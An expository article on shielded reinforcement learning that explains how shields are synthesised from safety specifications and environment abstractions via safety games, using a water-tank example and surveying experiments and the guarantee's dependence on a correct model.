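# Shielded reinforcement learning and the world model its safety depends on

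## A learning agent, a shield and the environment they act in

Shielding is a method for keeping a reinforcement-learning system safe, both while it learns and afterwards. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving scores for the results. A shield is a separate component that sits between the agent and its environment and lets through only the actions it classifies as safe. Many agents learn without explicitly predicting what their actions will do, but a shield needs some model of where an action would lead in order to block it before harm happens.

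The standard description of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the score the agent receives for doing so. For a delivery drone, the state might be its position, the actions might be the four compass directions, and the transition probabilities would account for the wind. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives the probability of each action. The agent's goal is the policy with the highest expected return,

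$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big].$$

The subscripts number the steps, and the discount factor makes later rewards count for less than early ones. Safety appears nowhere in this formula. If collisions matter, somebody has to write them into the reward or deal with them in some other way.

The agent does not know $P$ at the start, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet judge. In $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, a common scheme, the agent usually takes the action that looks best so far, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it takes a random one. Near a wall, that random action may cause a crash. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) notes that Q-learning, the algorithm described below, converges to the optimal values provided that the agent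 visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, which includes flying into the wall. Real training runs are finite, but the agent still has to try bad actions to learn accurate values for them.

An agent can still be dangerous after it stops exploring. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, demonstrates this with a drone that had to deliver a package in a grid of buildings while wind pushed it off course 5% of the time. Without a shield, the agent settled on the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building, even though the reward it learned from penalised collisions.

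### Learning with and without a model

Q-learning stores one number for each pair of state and action. The number $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return the agent can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s'$ is the state that followed. The transition probability $P$ does not appear in the update. The environment drew $s'$ according to $P$, but the agent sees only $s'$, uses it to adjust one value in its table, and keeps no record of it. The finished table ranks the drone's possible moves but does not predict where the drone will be a second from now.

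An agent that learns this way has to crash before it can learn that an action is dangerous. Suppose the table entry for "fly north" beside a wall starts at zero, a crash loses the agent 10 points and ends the flight, and the learning rate is one half. The first crash lowers the entry to −5, the second to −7.5 and the third to −8.75. Before the first crash, the entry was the same as for any harmless action the agent had not tried. A neural network in place of the table can generalize from one wall to similar ones, but it still needs a crash to learn from.

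Q-learning is the textbook case of a model-free learner, one that learns values or a policy from experience without estimating transition probabilities. (Some networks trained in this way turn out to encode predictions anyway.) A model-based agent holds a world model, meaning anything that predicts what the environment will do after an action, and uses it to choose actions or to train its policy. In the simplest version that Chi and colleagues describe, the agent tries each action $N$ times in each state and counts:

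$$\widehat{P}(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\text{number of times } s' \text{ followed}}{N}.$$

It then computes the best policy for the estimated MDP, as though the estimates were the truth.

A learned model can serve a new task without fresh data, while model-free methods often need less memory and adapt as the environment changes. Plain Q-learning is simple, but by the bounds that Chi and colleagues present, it needs roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples on hard problems as the best model-based methods, or a hundred times as many when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Where trials can end in crashes, the extra samples add risk as well as computation.

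Having a model does not by itself make a model-based agent safe, though. If the agent learns its model by counting outcomes, it has to experience bad outcomes before the model can include them. Say an action leads to a crash 5% of the time and the agent has tried it ten times. There is a 60% chance that it has seen no crash, in which case its model puts the probability of a crash at zero. Safety during training therefore depends on where the agent's knowledge of harm comes from, and an agent of either kind that starts with no knowledge can get it only by experiencing harmful outcomes.

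### The shielded loop

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the alternative with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, a controller sets the inlet valve to open or closed. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must stay in place for at least three seconds to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so the learner has to find the levels that use the least energy.

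In one round of the loop, the valve is closed, and the learner observes the water level and proposes to open it. The shield checks the proposal against the level and the time since the last switch. At 80 litres it passes the proposal on. At 95 litres it keeps the valve closed, because once opened the valve must stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres could flow in and none out, making the tank overflow. The environment then advances by one second, and the learner receives the new level and a reward that reflects the energy used.

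The exact cut-off is 93 litres. From there the level can reach at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100, which the rules forbid. At the bottom of the tank, the shield holds the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away before a closed valve may open again. In both places the shield steps in while the level is still allowed, because a few seconds later no valve setting would keep it within the rules.

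This arrangement, in which the shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary, is called post-shielding ("post-posed" in the early papers). In pre-shielding, or "preemptive" shielding, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. Pre-shielding suits the many current algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Post-shielding requires less of the learner, and Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it works even on a policy that no longer learns.

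The learner and the shield both take part in the loop, but the system also depends on the people who set up the shield. The learner ranks actions, which it can do without representing a flow rate, and the shield blocks the unsafe ones. The people provided the assumption that the inflow never exceeds 2 litres per second. They also wrote the safety specification, a formal statement of what must never happen. It is usually written in temporal logic, a notation for claims about sequences of events, such as "the level is always below 100". Their simplified model of the environment, called the abstraction, can leave out a great deal. The tank's abstraction has ranges where an MDP would have probabilities, and it omits the heater. Before training begins, a synthesis algorithm builds the shield from the specification and the abstraction.

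### Penalties, budgets and shields

Shielding is one of three families of safe reinforcement learning that *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes. The oldest idea is to change the reward so that unsafe actions lose points. Another is to leave the reward alone, add a second signal $c$ that counts the cost of unsafe behaviour, and look for the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy

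$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

for some budget $d$. Shielding changes neither the reward nor the objective. It changes which actions can reach the environment.

A penalty can work in the end. In another of the article's demonstrations, a drone had to avoid a second drone that was trying to hit it. The unshielded learner, which lost points for each collision, eventually learned to keep clear and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. But it took far longer and collided many times along the way, while the shielded learner never collided.

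Alshiekh and colleagues tried raising the penalty for unsafe behaviour without a shield. Their robot had to visit coloured regions of a small grid in a fixed order without hitting walls or staying too long on a bomb. With large penalties and no shield, it still broke the rules during training. It also failed to reach the top score, which both the shielded robot and an unshielded one with ordinary penalties reached. In their driving task, the unshielded car was still crashing when the simulation ended. These are toy problems, and a better learner would crash less, but a penalty can affect the agent only after the agent has incurred it, either in the same situation or in a similar one.

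A limit on expected cost states the designer's wishes more explicitly than a reward penalty, because nobody has to guess how many points a collision is worth. As a safety guarantee, it has two weaknesses. First, the limit applies to an average, so a limit of one collision per hundred flights still allows one flight in a hundred to crash. Second, the constraint describes the policy the designer hopes training will produce. During training, the learner estimates costs from experience, just as it estimates rewards, so even a limit of zero cannot steer it away from a cost it has not yet observed.

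Shielding is therefore the only one of the three that can by itself promise safety during training, and that promise depends on the model behind the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues explain this with a general point from earlier surveys, that a learner needs outside knowledge to explore without ever entering an undesirable state. One could also give such knowledge to a learner that uses penalties or a budget, for example by ruling out certain actions in advance, but that restriction would then be what ensures safety, and it would amount to a shield.

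### Where shields came from

The idea of a component that only forbids actions is older than its use in machine learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems such as factory lines, which move from one discrete event to the next. Their theory divides events into those that a supervisor can disable and those it cannot. Given a finite-state model of the plant and a specification of legal behaviour, the theory gives a way to compute the supervisor that disables as little as possible. Without that last condition, a supervisor could often meet the specification trivially by disabling everything it can. The theory was poorly received at first. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that a reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and that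 only the third journal accepted the main paper.

The word "shield" comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addresses circuits that are too complex to verify or come from a supplier who keeps the source code secret. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. However elaborate its timing logic, the controller must follow three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never switches from one road to the other without a phase of red for both. The shield monitors the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it would break one of these rules. Since the shield doesn't depend on the controller's internal workings, it can be used with any controller for that crossing.

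Two years later Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues replaced the controller with a learning agent. Building the shield now also required an abstraction of the environment. The traffic light had not needed one, because its rules concern the lights themselves, which the shield sets directly. The rule for the water tank concerns the water level, which the valve only influences, so the abstraction has to include how the valve affects the level.

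Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, independently arrived at much the same architecture from theorem proving. They describe a physical system by differential equations, prove a controller safe with the proof assistant KeYmaera X, and let the learner choose freely among the actions that the proof covers. They tested this on a car following another car. After 100,000 training steps in a simulation that matched the equations, plain Q-learning had produced a policy that crashed from 10,492 of 12,848 starting states from which a crash was avoidable. The policy trained inside the verified limits crashed from none of them, but from 12,375 it braked too much and fell too far behind the car in front.

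In all of this work on shields, the guarantee holds regardless of how the guarded component works internally. Fulton and Platzer state their theorem for a generic learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues write that their shield depends only on the observed inputs and outputs, the abstraction and the specification. Filling the water-tank learner's Q-table with random numbers would make the heater waste energy, but the tank would not overflow. So the proof cannot depend on anything the learner has found out about water.

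## How a shield is computed from a model of the environment

The synthesis algorithm turns the safety specification and the abstraction into a game between the environment and the system, which consists of the learner and its shield. The system wins if it never violates the specification. The algorithm finds the positions from which the system can guarantee a win, and the shield permits only the actions that lead to those positions. Alshiekh and colleagues took this method from reactive synthesis, a field that generates controllers from logical rules instead of checking controllers that people have written.

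### From rules to a game

In linear temporal logic, the rules for the water tank are

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathsf{G}(\text{level}>0)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}(\text{level}<100)\\
&\wedge\;\mathsf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathsf{X}\,\text{close})\rightarrow(\mathsf{XX}\,\text{close}\wedge\mathsf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big)\\
&\wedge\;\mathsf{G}\big((\text{close}\wedge\mathsf{X}\,\text{open})\rightarrow(\mathsf{XX}\,\text{open}\wedge\mathsf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big).
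\end{aligned}
$$

$\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step", where each step lasts one second. The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds, and the third line requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more seconds.

All four are safety rules, which means that a run that breaks one has broken it by some definite moment and nothing that happens later can repair it. A finite automaton can therefore detect violations, and existing algorithms translate the formula into one. At each step the automaton reads a label and an action and moves to its next state, entering an error state at the moment of a violation. The label is what the shield observes of the real situation, and the labelling function $f$ assigns a label to each state of the MDP. The tank's automaton has to record the last valve setting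 and whether that setting must stay in place for two more seconds, one more or none. Six states are enough, besides the error state.

On its own, this automaton would register an overflow only once the tank had overflowed. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The abstraction makes it possible to predict an overflow in advance. It is a second automaton that reads the same labels and actions, but it enters its error state when the environment does something the model rules out. An open valve changes the tank's level by 0 to +2 litres a second (1 to 2 litres in, 0 to 1 out), and a closed one changes it by −1 to 0. If the level jumped from 50 to 53 litres within a second, the abstraction would enter its error state.

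An automaton is an abstraction of an MDP if nothing the MDP can do drives the automaton into an error state. The automaton may also accept behaviour that the MDP never shows. It contains no probabilities, so a rise of 2 litres counts the same whether it happens every second or once a year.

To build the game, the algorithm runs the two automata side by side. A game state $g=(u,m)$ pairs a state $u$ of the specification automaton with a state $m$ of the abstraction. In each round the environment picks a label $l$, the system answers with an action $a$, and both automata move:

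$$\delta(g,l,a)=\big(\delta_{\varphi}(u,(l,a)),\;\delta_{M}(m,(l,a))\big).$$

If $F_\varphi$ and $F_M$ are the non-error states of the two automata, the states that count as safe for the system are

$$F=\{(u,m)\;:\;u\in F_\varphi\ \text{ or }\ m\notin F_M\}.$$

Under the second condition, the system wins whenever the environment does something that the abstraction excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues call the resulting position a "paradise state". Without this condition, the environment player could win every game by filling the tank from 50 litres to 100 in one second, and no shield would exist. The condition also means that the shield's guarantee does not hold if the real tank ever fills that fast.

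The computation treats the environment as an opponent so that the shield's guarantee must cover every outcome the abstraction allows, including the worst one.

### Working backwards to the winning region

The winning region $W$ is the set of game states from which the system can avoid every violation, whatever the environment player does. The algorithm finds it by elimination. It starts with all safe states and keeps discarding those from which the environment can force the play out of the remaining set:

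$$Z_0=F,\qquad Z_{i+1}=\{g\in Z_i\;:\;\text{for every } l\in L \text{ there is an } a\in A \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a)\in Z_i\}.$$

The sets can only shrink, and there are finitely many states, so at some point a pass removes nothing. What remains is $W$.

```
Z ← F
repeat
    R ← states g in Z for which some label l
        leaves no action a with δ(g, l, a) in Z
    Z ← Z without R
until R is empty
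W ← Z
```

The tank is small enough to do by hand, in whole litres. Let a game state record the valve setting the system last chose, the number of seconds it still has to hold, and the level at which the system chose it. With levels from 1 to 99 that makes 6 × 99 = 594 states. The first pass removes the nine from which the very next reading could break a rule, which are those with the valve closed at 1 litre or open at 98 or 99. The second pass removes six more. One of them has the valve closed at 2 litres with two seconds still to hold: the next reading may be 1, the valve has to stay closed, and the first pass has already discarded that position. The third pass removes three states and the fourth none. Only 18 states are lost, and the winning region looks like this:

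| Valve setting just chosen | Seconds still to hold | Winning levels (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| open | 2 | 1 to 93 |
| open | 1 | 1 to 95 |
| open | 0 | 1 to 97 |
| closed | 2 | 4 to 99 |
| closed | 1 | 3 to 99 |
| closed | 0 | 2 to 99 |

The table yields the shield's cut-offs for switching the valve. A closed valve may open only at 93 litres or below, because opening it leads to the top row and 94 + 3 × 2 = 100. An open valve may close only at 4 litres or above, because closing it leads to the fourth row and 3 − 3 × 1 = 0. Once the valve has completed its three seconds, it may stay closed down to 2 litres and must open at 1, or, if it is open, it may stay open up to 97 litres and must close at 98.

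Alshiekh and colleagues encode the tank slightly differently. They merge all violations into one error state and all impossible observations into one paradise state, which leaves a game with 602 states. They, too, find that all but a few states are winning.

The loop above rescans every remaining state on each pass. A faster version starts from the unsafe states and follows transitions backwards, so it looks at each transition only once. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes the computation this way. The set that grows outwards from the unsafe states is their "attractor", and the winning region is everything outside it. The running time is then proportional to the size of the game graph, which is about as fast as such problems can be solved, but is still a problem when the graph is large.

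The winning region can also be empty. With the same valve and flows, a 7-litre tank has no shield, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, so the valve could never safely open. An 8-litre tank is just large enough. When no safe action exists, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests lowering the safety requirements. In this example, one could also use a bigger tank or a faster valve.

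So far the shield has read the level without delay. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes how to solve the game when readings arrive late. The shield must then allow only actions that are safe in every state the system may have reached since the last reading, and it can narrow those states down by keeping a record of recent actions. If the tank's readings are one second old, an open valve has to close at a reading of 96 instead of 98, because the true level may already be 98. Handling delay makes the game larger, because it needs a separate copy of each state for every possible sequence of recent actions.

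### Listing safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

Once the algorithm has $W$, the shield itself takes one more line. A pre-shield returns the set

$$\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,l)=\{a\in A\;:\;\delta(g,l,a)\in W\},$$

while a post-shield returns a single action. If the learner's proposal belongs to $\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,l)$, the post-shield passes it on. Otherwise it substitutes some fixed member of that set.

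Neither can run out of safe actions as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. By the definition of $W$, whatever the label, at least one action leads to another state in $W$, where the same holds. The heavy computation is finished before training starts, so during training the shield only has to keep track of $g$ and look up which actions are safe.

When a post-shield blocks one position of a two-position valve, it can only substitute the other. A robot that can move in four directions may have three safe alternatives to a blocked move, and the original construction picks one arbitrarily. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner submit a ranking, such as north, then east, then west. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and picks one of its own only if the whole list is unsafe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer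 (2026) let the user choose the replacement rule, such as taking a fixed action like braking, or taking the safe action with the highest Q-value. In a game like the tank's, the choice can affect only the learner's performance, because every candidate leads back into the winning region.

The terms are not quite standard. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses "pre-shield" for a shield that is in place while the controller learns and "post-shield" for one added only afterwards. In the paper's experiments, shielding from the start worked better. This result concerns when to install a shield, and does not settle whether giving the controller a list of allowed actions is better than replacing its unsafe ones.

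### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

Alshiekh and colleagues also require minimal interference, meaning that the shield should forbid an action only if it could lead to a violation of the specification. Without this requirement, a shield could permit only one safe action in each state, which would keep the tank from overflowing but leave the learner nothing to decide.

For safety games, the rule "stay inside $W$" meets this requirement. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) gives a theorem, credited to earlier work, that a player wins by avoiding every move out of the winning region, and that every winning strategy avoids those moves. Safety games thus have a most permissive winning strategy that contains all the others. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and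 Topcu, 2015) had already applied permissive strategies to learning. It computes one first, then lets the learner look for the optimal behaviour within it. Alshiekh and colleagues object that this method does not work with function approximation, such as neural networks, which rules out complex tasks. They add that the computation needed for a shield depends only on the specification and a very abstract model, so parts of the system irrelevant to safety do not increase it.

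Their own proof of minimal interference extends the argument from the game back to MDPs. Suppose the shield blocks an action $a$ after some history. The proof constructs a second MDP that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which every continuation that the abstraction allows has a positive probability. Since the shield blocked $a$, taking it would lead outside $W$, where the environment player can force a violation. Because the specification is a safety property, the violation occurs after finitely many steps, so the moves that force it have a positive probability of occurring by chance in the constructed MDP. Allowing $a$ would therefore create a positive probability of a violation that no later intervention could remove, and neither the abstraction nor the history rules out that this second MDP is the real environment.

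So the shield interferes as little as possible for a given abstraction, but that abstraction may be more cautious than the real environment requires. If the tank's inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be harmless, since the level could reach at most 99.5 litres. A shield computed with an assumed maximum of 2 litres per second would still block it. The proof also shows only that harm is possible, so the shield blocks an action that fails once in a million times just as it blocks one that always fails, unless its designers switch to a probabilistic shield.

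Bloem and colleagues defined minimal interference for their hardware shields by how long a correction lasts. Once a violation has become unavoidable for some future inputs, the shield may deviate from the circuit's output for at most $k$ consecutive steps before returning control to the circuit. If a second violation occurs during that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviations.

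The theorem does not extend to requirements that something good must eventually happen, such as "the drone delivers its package at some point". A drone that has hovered for a year has still not broken that rule, so there is no single step that a shield could forbid. Anand and colleagues need an extra condition for such goals: if the play passes certain points infinitely often, the player must also infinitely often take one of the moves that make progress. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions a partial remedy, in which the shield only keeps the agent out of states where success has become impossible. For the drone, the shield would prevent the battery from running too low to reach the destination.

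### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five simulated tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Learner | What the shield enforced | Time to compute the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | tabular Q-learning | no crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | faster |
| 15×9 grid | tabular Q-learning | no crashes into walls or another robot | 0.6 seconds | faster |
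| Car on a square circuit | deep Q-network | no crashes into walls | 2 seconds | faster |
| *Seaquest* (Atari game) | deep Q-network | surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface too early without divers | not stated | none |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a close relative | water level and valve timing | under 1 second | much faster |

The shielded learners followed the rules in every task, as the theory predicts. The effect on learning was harder to predict, because blocking actions could also have slowed the learners down.

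In the 15×9 grid, a robot had to visit two coloured regions while another robot circled the centre. The experiment varied how many actions the learner ranked and whether it lost points for blocked actions. Only the learner that ranked three actions and lost no points found the best route, while the others learned a worse one. Longer rankings help because the learner can update several table entries at once. After a rejected proposal, a learner that submits one action updates at least two entries, and one that ranks three actions updates up to four.

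A shield may need to observe very little. In the car example, the learner received the car's position and heading and chose among eight directions, while the shield received only which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moved 3 pixels and could turn at most 7.5 degrees per step, so its fastest quarter turn took 12 steps and 36 pixels of travel, and a warning at 60 pixels left it room to turn away.

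In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine that picks up divers. The learner received only the screen images, while the shield took the depth, oxygen supply and number of divers directly from the game simulator. This made shielding much easier than it would be for a real submarine with only a camera. In the tank experiment, the simulator's energy cost had several local minima, to make the best water levels hard to find. Q-learning and SARSA both found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but took significantly less time with it.

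These are early demonstrations on small problems. The two grid shields used an exact model of the grid, so they did not test how well a rough abstraction works. The paper presents its results mostly as learning curves and gives no table of violations. The experiments do show that the construction runs as designed and that, in these tasks, a correct shield did not hurt learning and usually sped it up.

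### What the model can leave out

A shield's model can be far simpler than the environment because the specification refers only to labels. The model needs to include a feature of the environment only if a rule mentions it or it affects something a rule mentions. The tank's heater meets neither condition, so the abstraction omits it, even though the heater is the reason for using a learner. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* names the temperature and the destination as features the model can omit. The model must still include the wind because it moves the drone, even though no rule mentions it.

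*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) shows how much leaving out irrelevant details can shrink the safety model for the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Each dot is either present or eaten, so every additional dot doubles the number of states. The dots determine the score but don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the safety model can ignore them. This reduced one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$. The model would need to include the dots if the ghosts sped up as the dots ran out. The paper's shield bounds the probability of being caught instead of excluding it, but the same reasoning about size applies to the safety games above.

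Even $10^{12}$ states were too many to handle at once, so Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately and split the work into many problems, each with a model of about a million states. For the largest maze, with four ghosts, they solved 269,426 such problems in about six hours, on the same type of processor that had computed the grid-world shields in two seconds or less. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

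The algorithm needs a finite game, so for physical systems with continuous states, the usual solution is to divide the state space into a grid of cells and treat each cell as one state. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) criticises such abstractions as typically either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse, and reports that automated tools often take hours even for simple systems with four variables. With 100 cells along each axis, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give $10^{12}$. Larger cells save time, but they mix safe and dangerous situations, and the shield has to treat the whole of a mixed cell as dangerous.

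Researchers have found ways to reduce this trade-off. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) transforms the state space before dividing it into cells, and proves that the shield's guarantee still holds for the original system. Brorholt and colleagues estimate the transitions between cells by sampling the system's behaviour at selected points. Their method works for systems too complicated to analyse exactly, but it provides strong statistical evidence of safety instead of a proof.

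The software has also become easier to use. Pranger and Könighofer's library computes a shield from within an ordinary Python training script, and for a family of grid worlds it also writes the formal model automatically. In one of their tests, an agent had to reach a goal while an adversary patrolled the grid. The shield was computed for the adversary's worst-case moves and allowed no risk. The shielded agent consistently avoided the adversary and soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that the library is still restricted to small state spaces because it stores every state of the model individually. For environments outside that family of grid worlds, an expert in formal modelling still has to write the model by hand.

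## What the safety theorem assumes, and whose model it mentions

Whether an expert writes the shield's model by hand or a library generates it, the resulting guarantee is a theorem about that model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove it for every environment that the abstraction covers and for every learner. Let $M$ be the abstraction, $f$ the labelling function and $\varphi$ the safety specification, and let $\mathrm{Cov}(M,f)$ be the set of all MDPs that, observed through $f$, never drive $M$ into its error state. If the run starts in the winning region, then

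$$
\forall E\in \mathrm{Cov}(M,f)\quad \forall \pi\quad \forall \rho\in\mathrm{Runs}(E,\pi,\text{shield}):\qquad f(\rho)\ \text{satisfies}\ \varphi .
$$

Here $E$ is the real environment. The learner $\pi$ is any rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far, including one that changes with experience. A run $\rho$ is any trajectory that the environment, the learner and the shield can produce together, and $f(\rho)$ is its sequence of labels and actions.

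The proof is by induction. The run starts in the winning region $W$. For every label the environment produces, the shield permits only actions that lead to another state in $W$, so the run stays in $W$. In every state of $W$, either the specification automaton is outside its error state or the abstraction is in its error state. The abstraction never enters its error state, because it covers $E$. The specification automaton therefore never enters its error state either, and the run breaks no rule.

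The learner appears in the argument only in the phrase "whichever permitted action the learner picks", so the argument does not depend on anything it has learned, correctly or not. The algorithm computes $W$ from the abstraction, and the last step relies on the abstraction covering the real environment. The model in the theorem is therefore the one that the designers gave the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues list one condition on the learner, that it can take the shield's state as an extra input, but their safety proof does not use it.

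### Replacing the learner, then the model

If someone trained the tank's learner to cause a flood, it would open the valve at 93 litres, the highest level at which the shield permits this, and try to leave it open. The shield would close the valve at 98 litres or above, and the level would never pass 99. If the learner instead had a perfect simulator of the tank and planned a minute ahead, it would save more energy and might never propose an action that the shield has to block, but the cut-off would still be 93 litres and the proof would be the same.

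In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues tested shields with five deep-learning algorithms on six grid tasks. With one of these, REINFORCE, the unshielded agent broke the rules in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded agent never did. They report that their main findings generally hold for the other algorithms.

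The same experiments also gave some unshielded agents part of the shield's information, a running list of the states they might be in. These agents learned faster but still made unsafe choices, because the list summarises the past and doesn't rule out any actions. In another test, an agent trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes, then broke the rules 1,867 times after the shield was abruptly removed. When the researchers removed the shield gradually, there were only 27 violations. An agent can therefore learn much of the safe behaviour that a shield enforces, but the theorem no longer applies once the shield is gone.

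The theorem covers fewer learners when the specification also requires the agent to reach a goal. Carr and colleagues prove that a shielded agent eventually reaches the goal if it is "fair", meaning that it keeps trying every permitted action in any state it keeps returning to. A random learner meets this condition, but a hostile one may not. The condition still concerns what the learner does, so a learner can meet it without knowing anything about the environment.

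In the next example, the learner is the same but the abstraction is wrong. The shield's model still limits inflow to 2 litres per second, but a plumber has fitted a wider pipe and the true inflow can reach 3. The learner selects "open" when the level is 93 litres, and the valve must then stay open for three seconds. Under the shield's model, the level can rise to at most 93 + 6 = 99 litres, so the shield allows the action. With the true inflow at 3 litres per second and nobody drawing water, the level reaches 93 + 9 = 102.

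The synthesis algorithm worked correctly in this example. With the correct figure, it would have produced a shield that lets the valve open only at 90 litres or below, since 91 + 9 = 100 breaks the rule. That shield would also close an open valve at 97 litres instead of 98. The outdated shield is wrong at only four levels. It lets the valve open at 91, 92 and 93 litres and stay open at 97. The proof uses no property of the learner that could make up for this.

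### Runs that contradict the abstraction

In the run with the wider pipe, the first reading after the valve opens is 96, a rise of 3 litres in one second. The abstraction excludes this rise, and the game counts any run that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the system by moving it to a "paradise state". Every action from that state leads back to it, and it belongs to the winning region, so the shield permits every action for the rest of the run. A shield built exactly to the 2017 definition therefore stops enforcing anything after a contradiction, including its outdated cut-offs.

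This can happen long before any danger. If the valve opens at 50 litres and the next reading is 53, the shield has already stopped working, and an hour later it would let the learner open the valve at 99 litres. The error can also stay hidden, because while somebody draws 1 litre per second, an inflow of 3 litres per second raises the level by only 2, which fits the model.

Alshiekh and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction, and that a contradiction proves the abstraction incorrect. Their argument also proves a weaker theorem, that no violation can come before the first contradiction, which needs no assumption about the environment. A designer can monitor for that contradiction and switch to a cautious backup controller when it occurs, though the warning may be short. In the run that starts at 93 litres, it comes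 two seconds before the overflow, when every choice already breaks a rule because leaving the valve open floods the tank and closing it violates the three-second limit. In a run where the valve stays open at 97 litres, the contradiction and the overflow appear in the same reading.

### When the learner's model and the shield's model disagree

A learner may also have a world model, and either model may be wrong. In the table below, the level is 92 litres and the true inflow can reach 3 litres per second, but a wrong model puts the maximum at 2. The learner wants to avoid a flood.

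| Learner's model | Shield's model | What happens | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | the learner keeps the valve closed | yes |
| wrong | right | the learner asks to open the valve and the shield refuses | yes |
| right | wrong | the learner keeps the valve closed, though the shield would let it open | no |
| wrong | wrong | the valve opens and the level may reach 101 | no |

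If learner and shield use the same model, they are right or wrong together, and only the top and bottom rows can occur.

When the shield's model is wrong and the learner is right, the learner's knowledge prevents a flood only as long as the learner acts on it. One exploratory action at 92 litres could be enough to overflow the tank. This knowledge adds nothing to the guarantee when the shield's model is right.

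A wrong shield can also cause an accident that the learner would have avoided. For example, a delivery drone's shield might rely on last year's map, which shows a building to the east, since demolished, and free air to the north, where a crane now stands. The learner has a camera and proposes to fly east. The shield blocks this and substitutes north, and the drone hits the crane. This is worse than the failure that *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes, in which a shield does not protect against a state that its model wrongly treats as harmless. Designers could let the learner overrule the shield in cases like the drone's, but then the guarantee would depend on the learner's knowledge, and they built the shield to avoid that dependence.

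### Covering the environment

The most common objection to guarantees of this kind is that no model matches the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay about AI systems in general, argues that the proofs concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal Dickson criticises, accepts this but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. The tank's abstraction is accurate in this sense as long as its ranges contain the true values.

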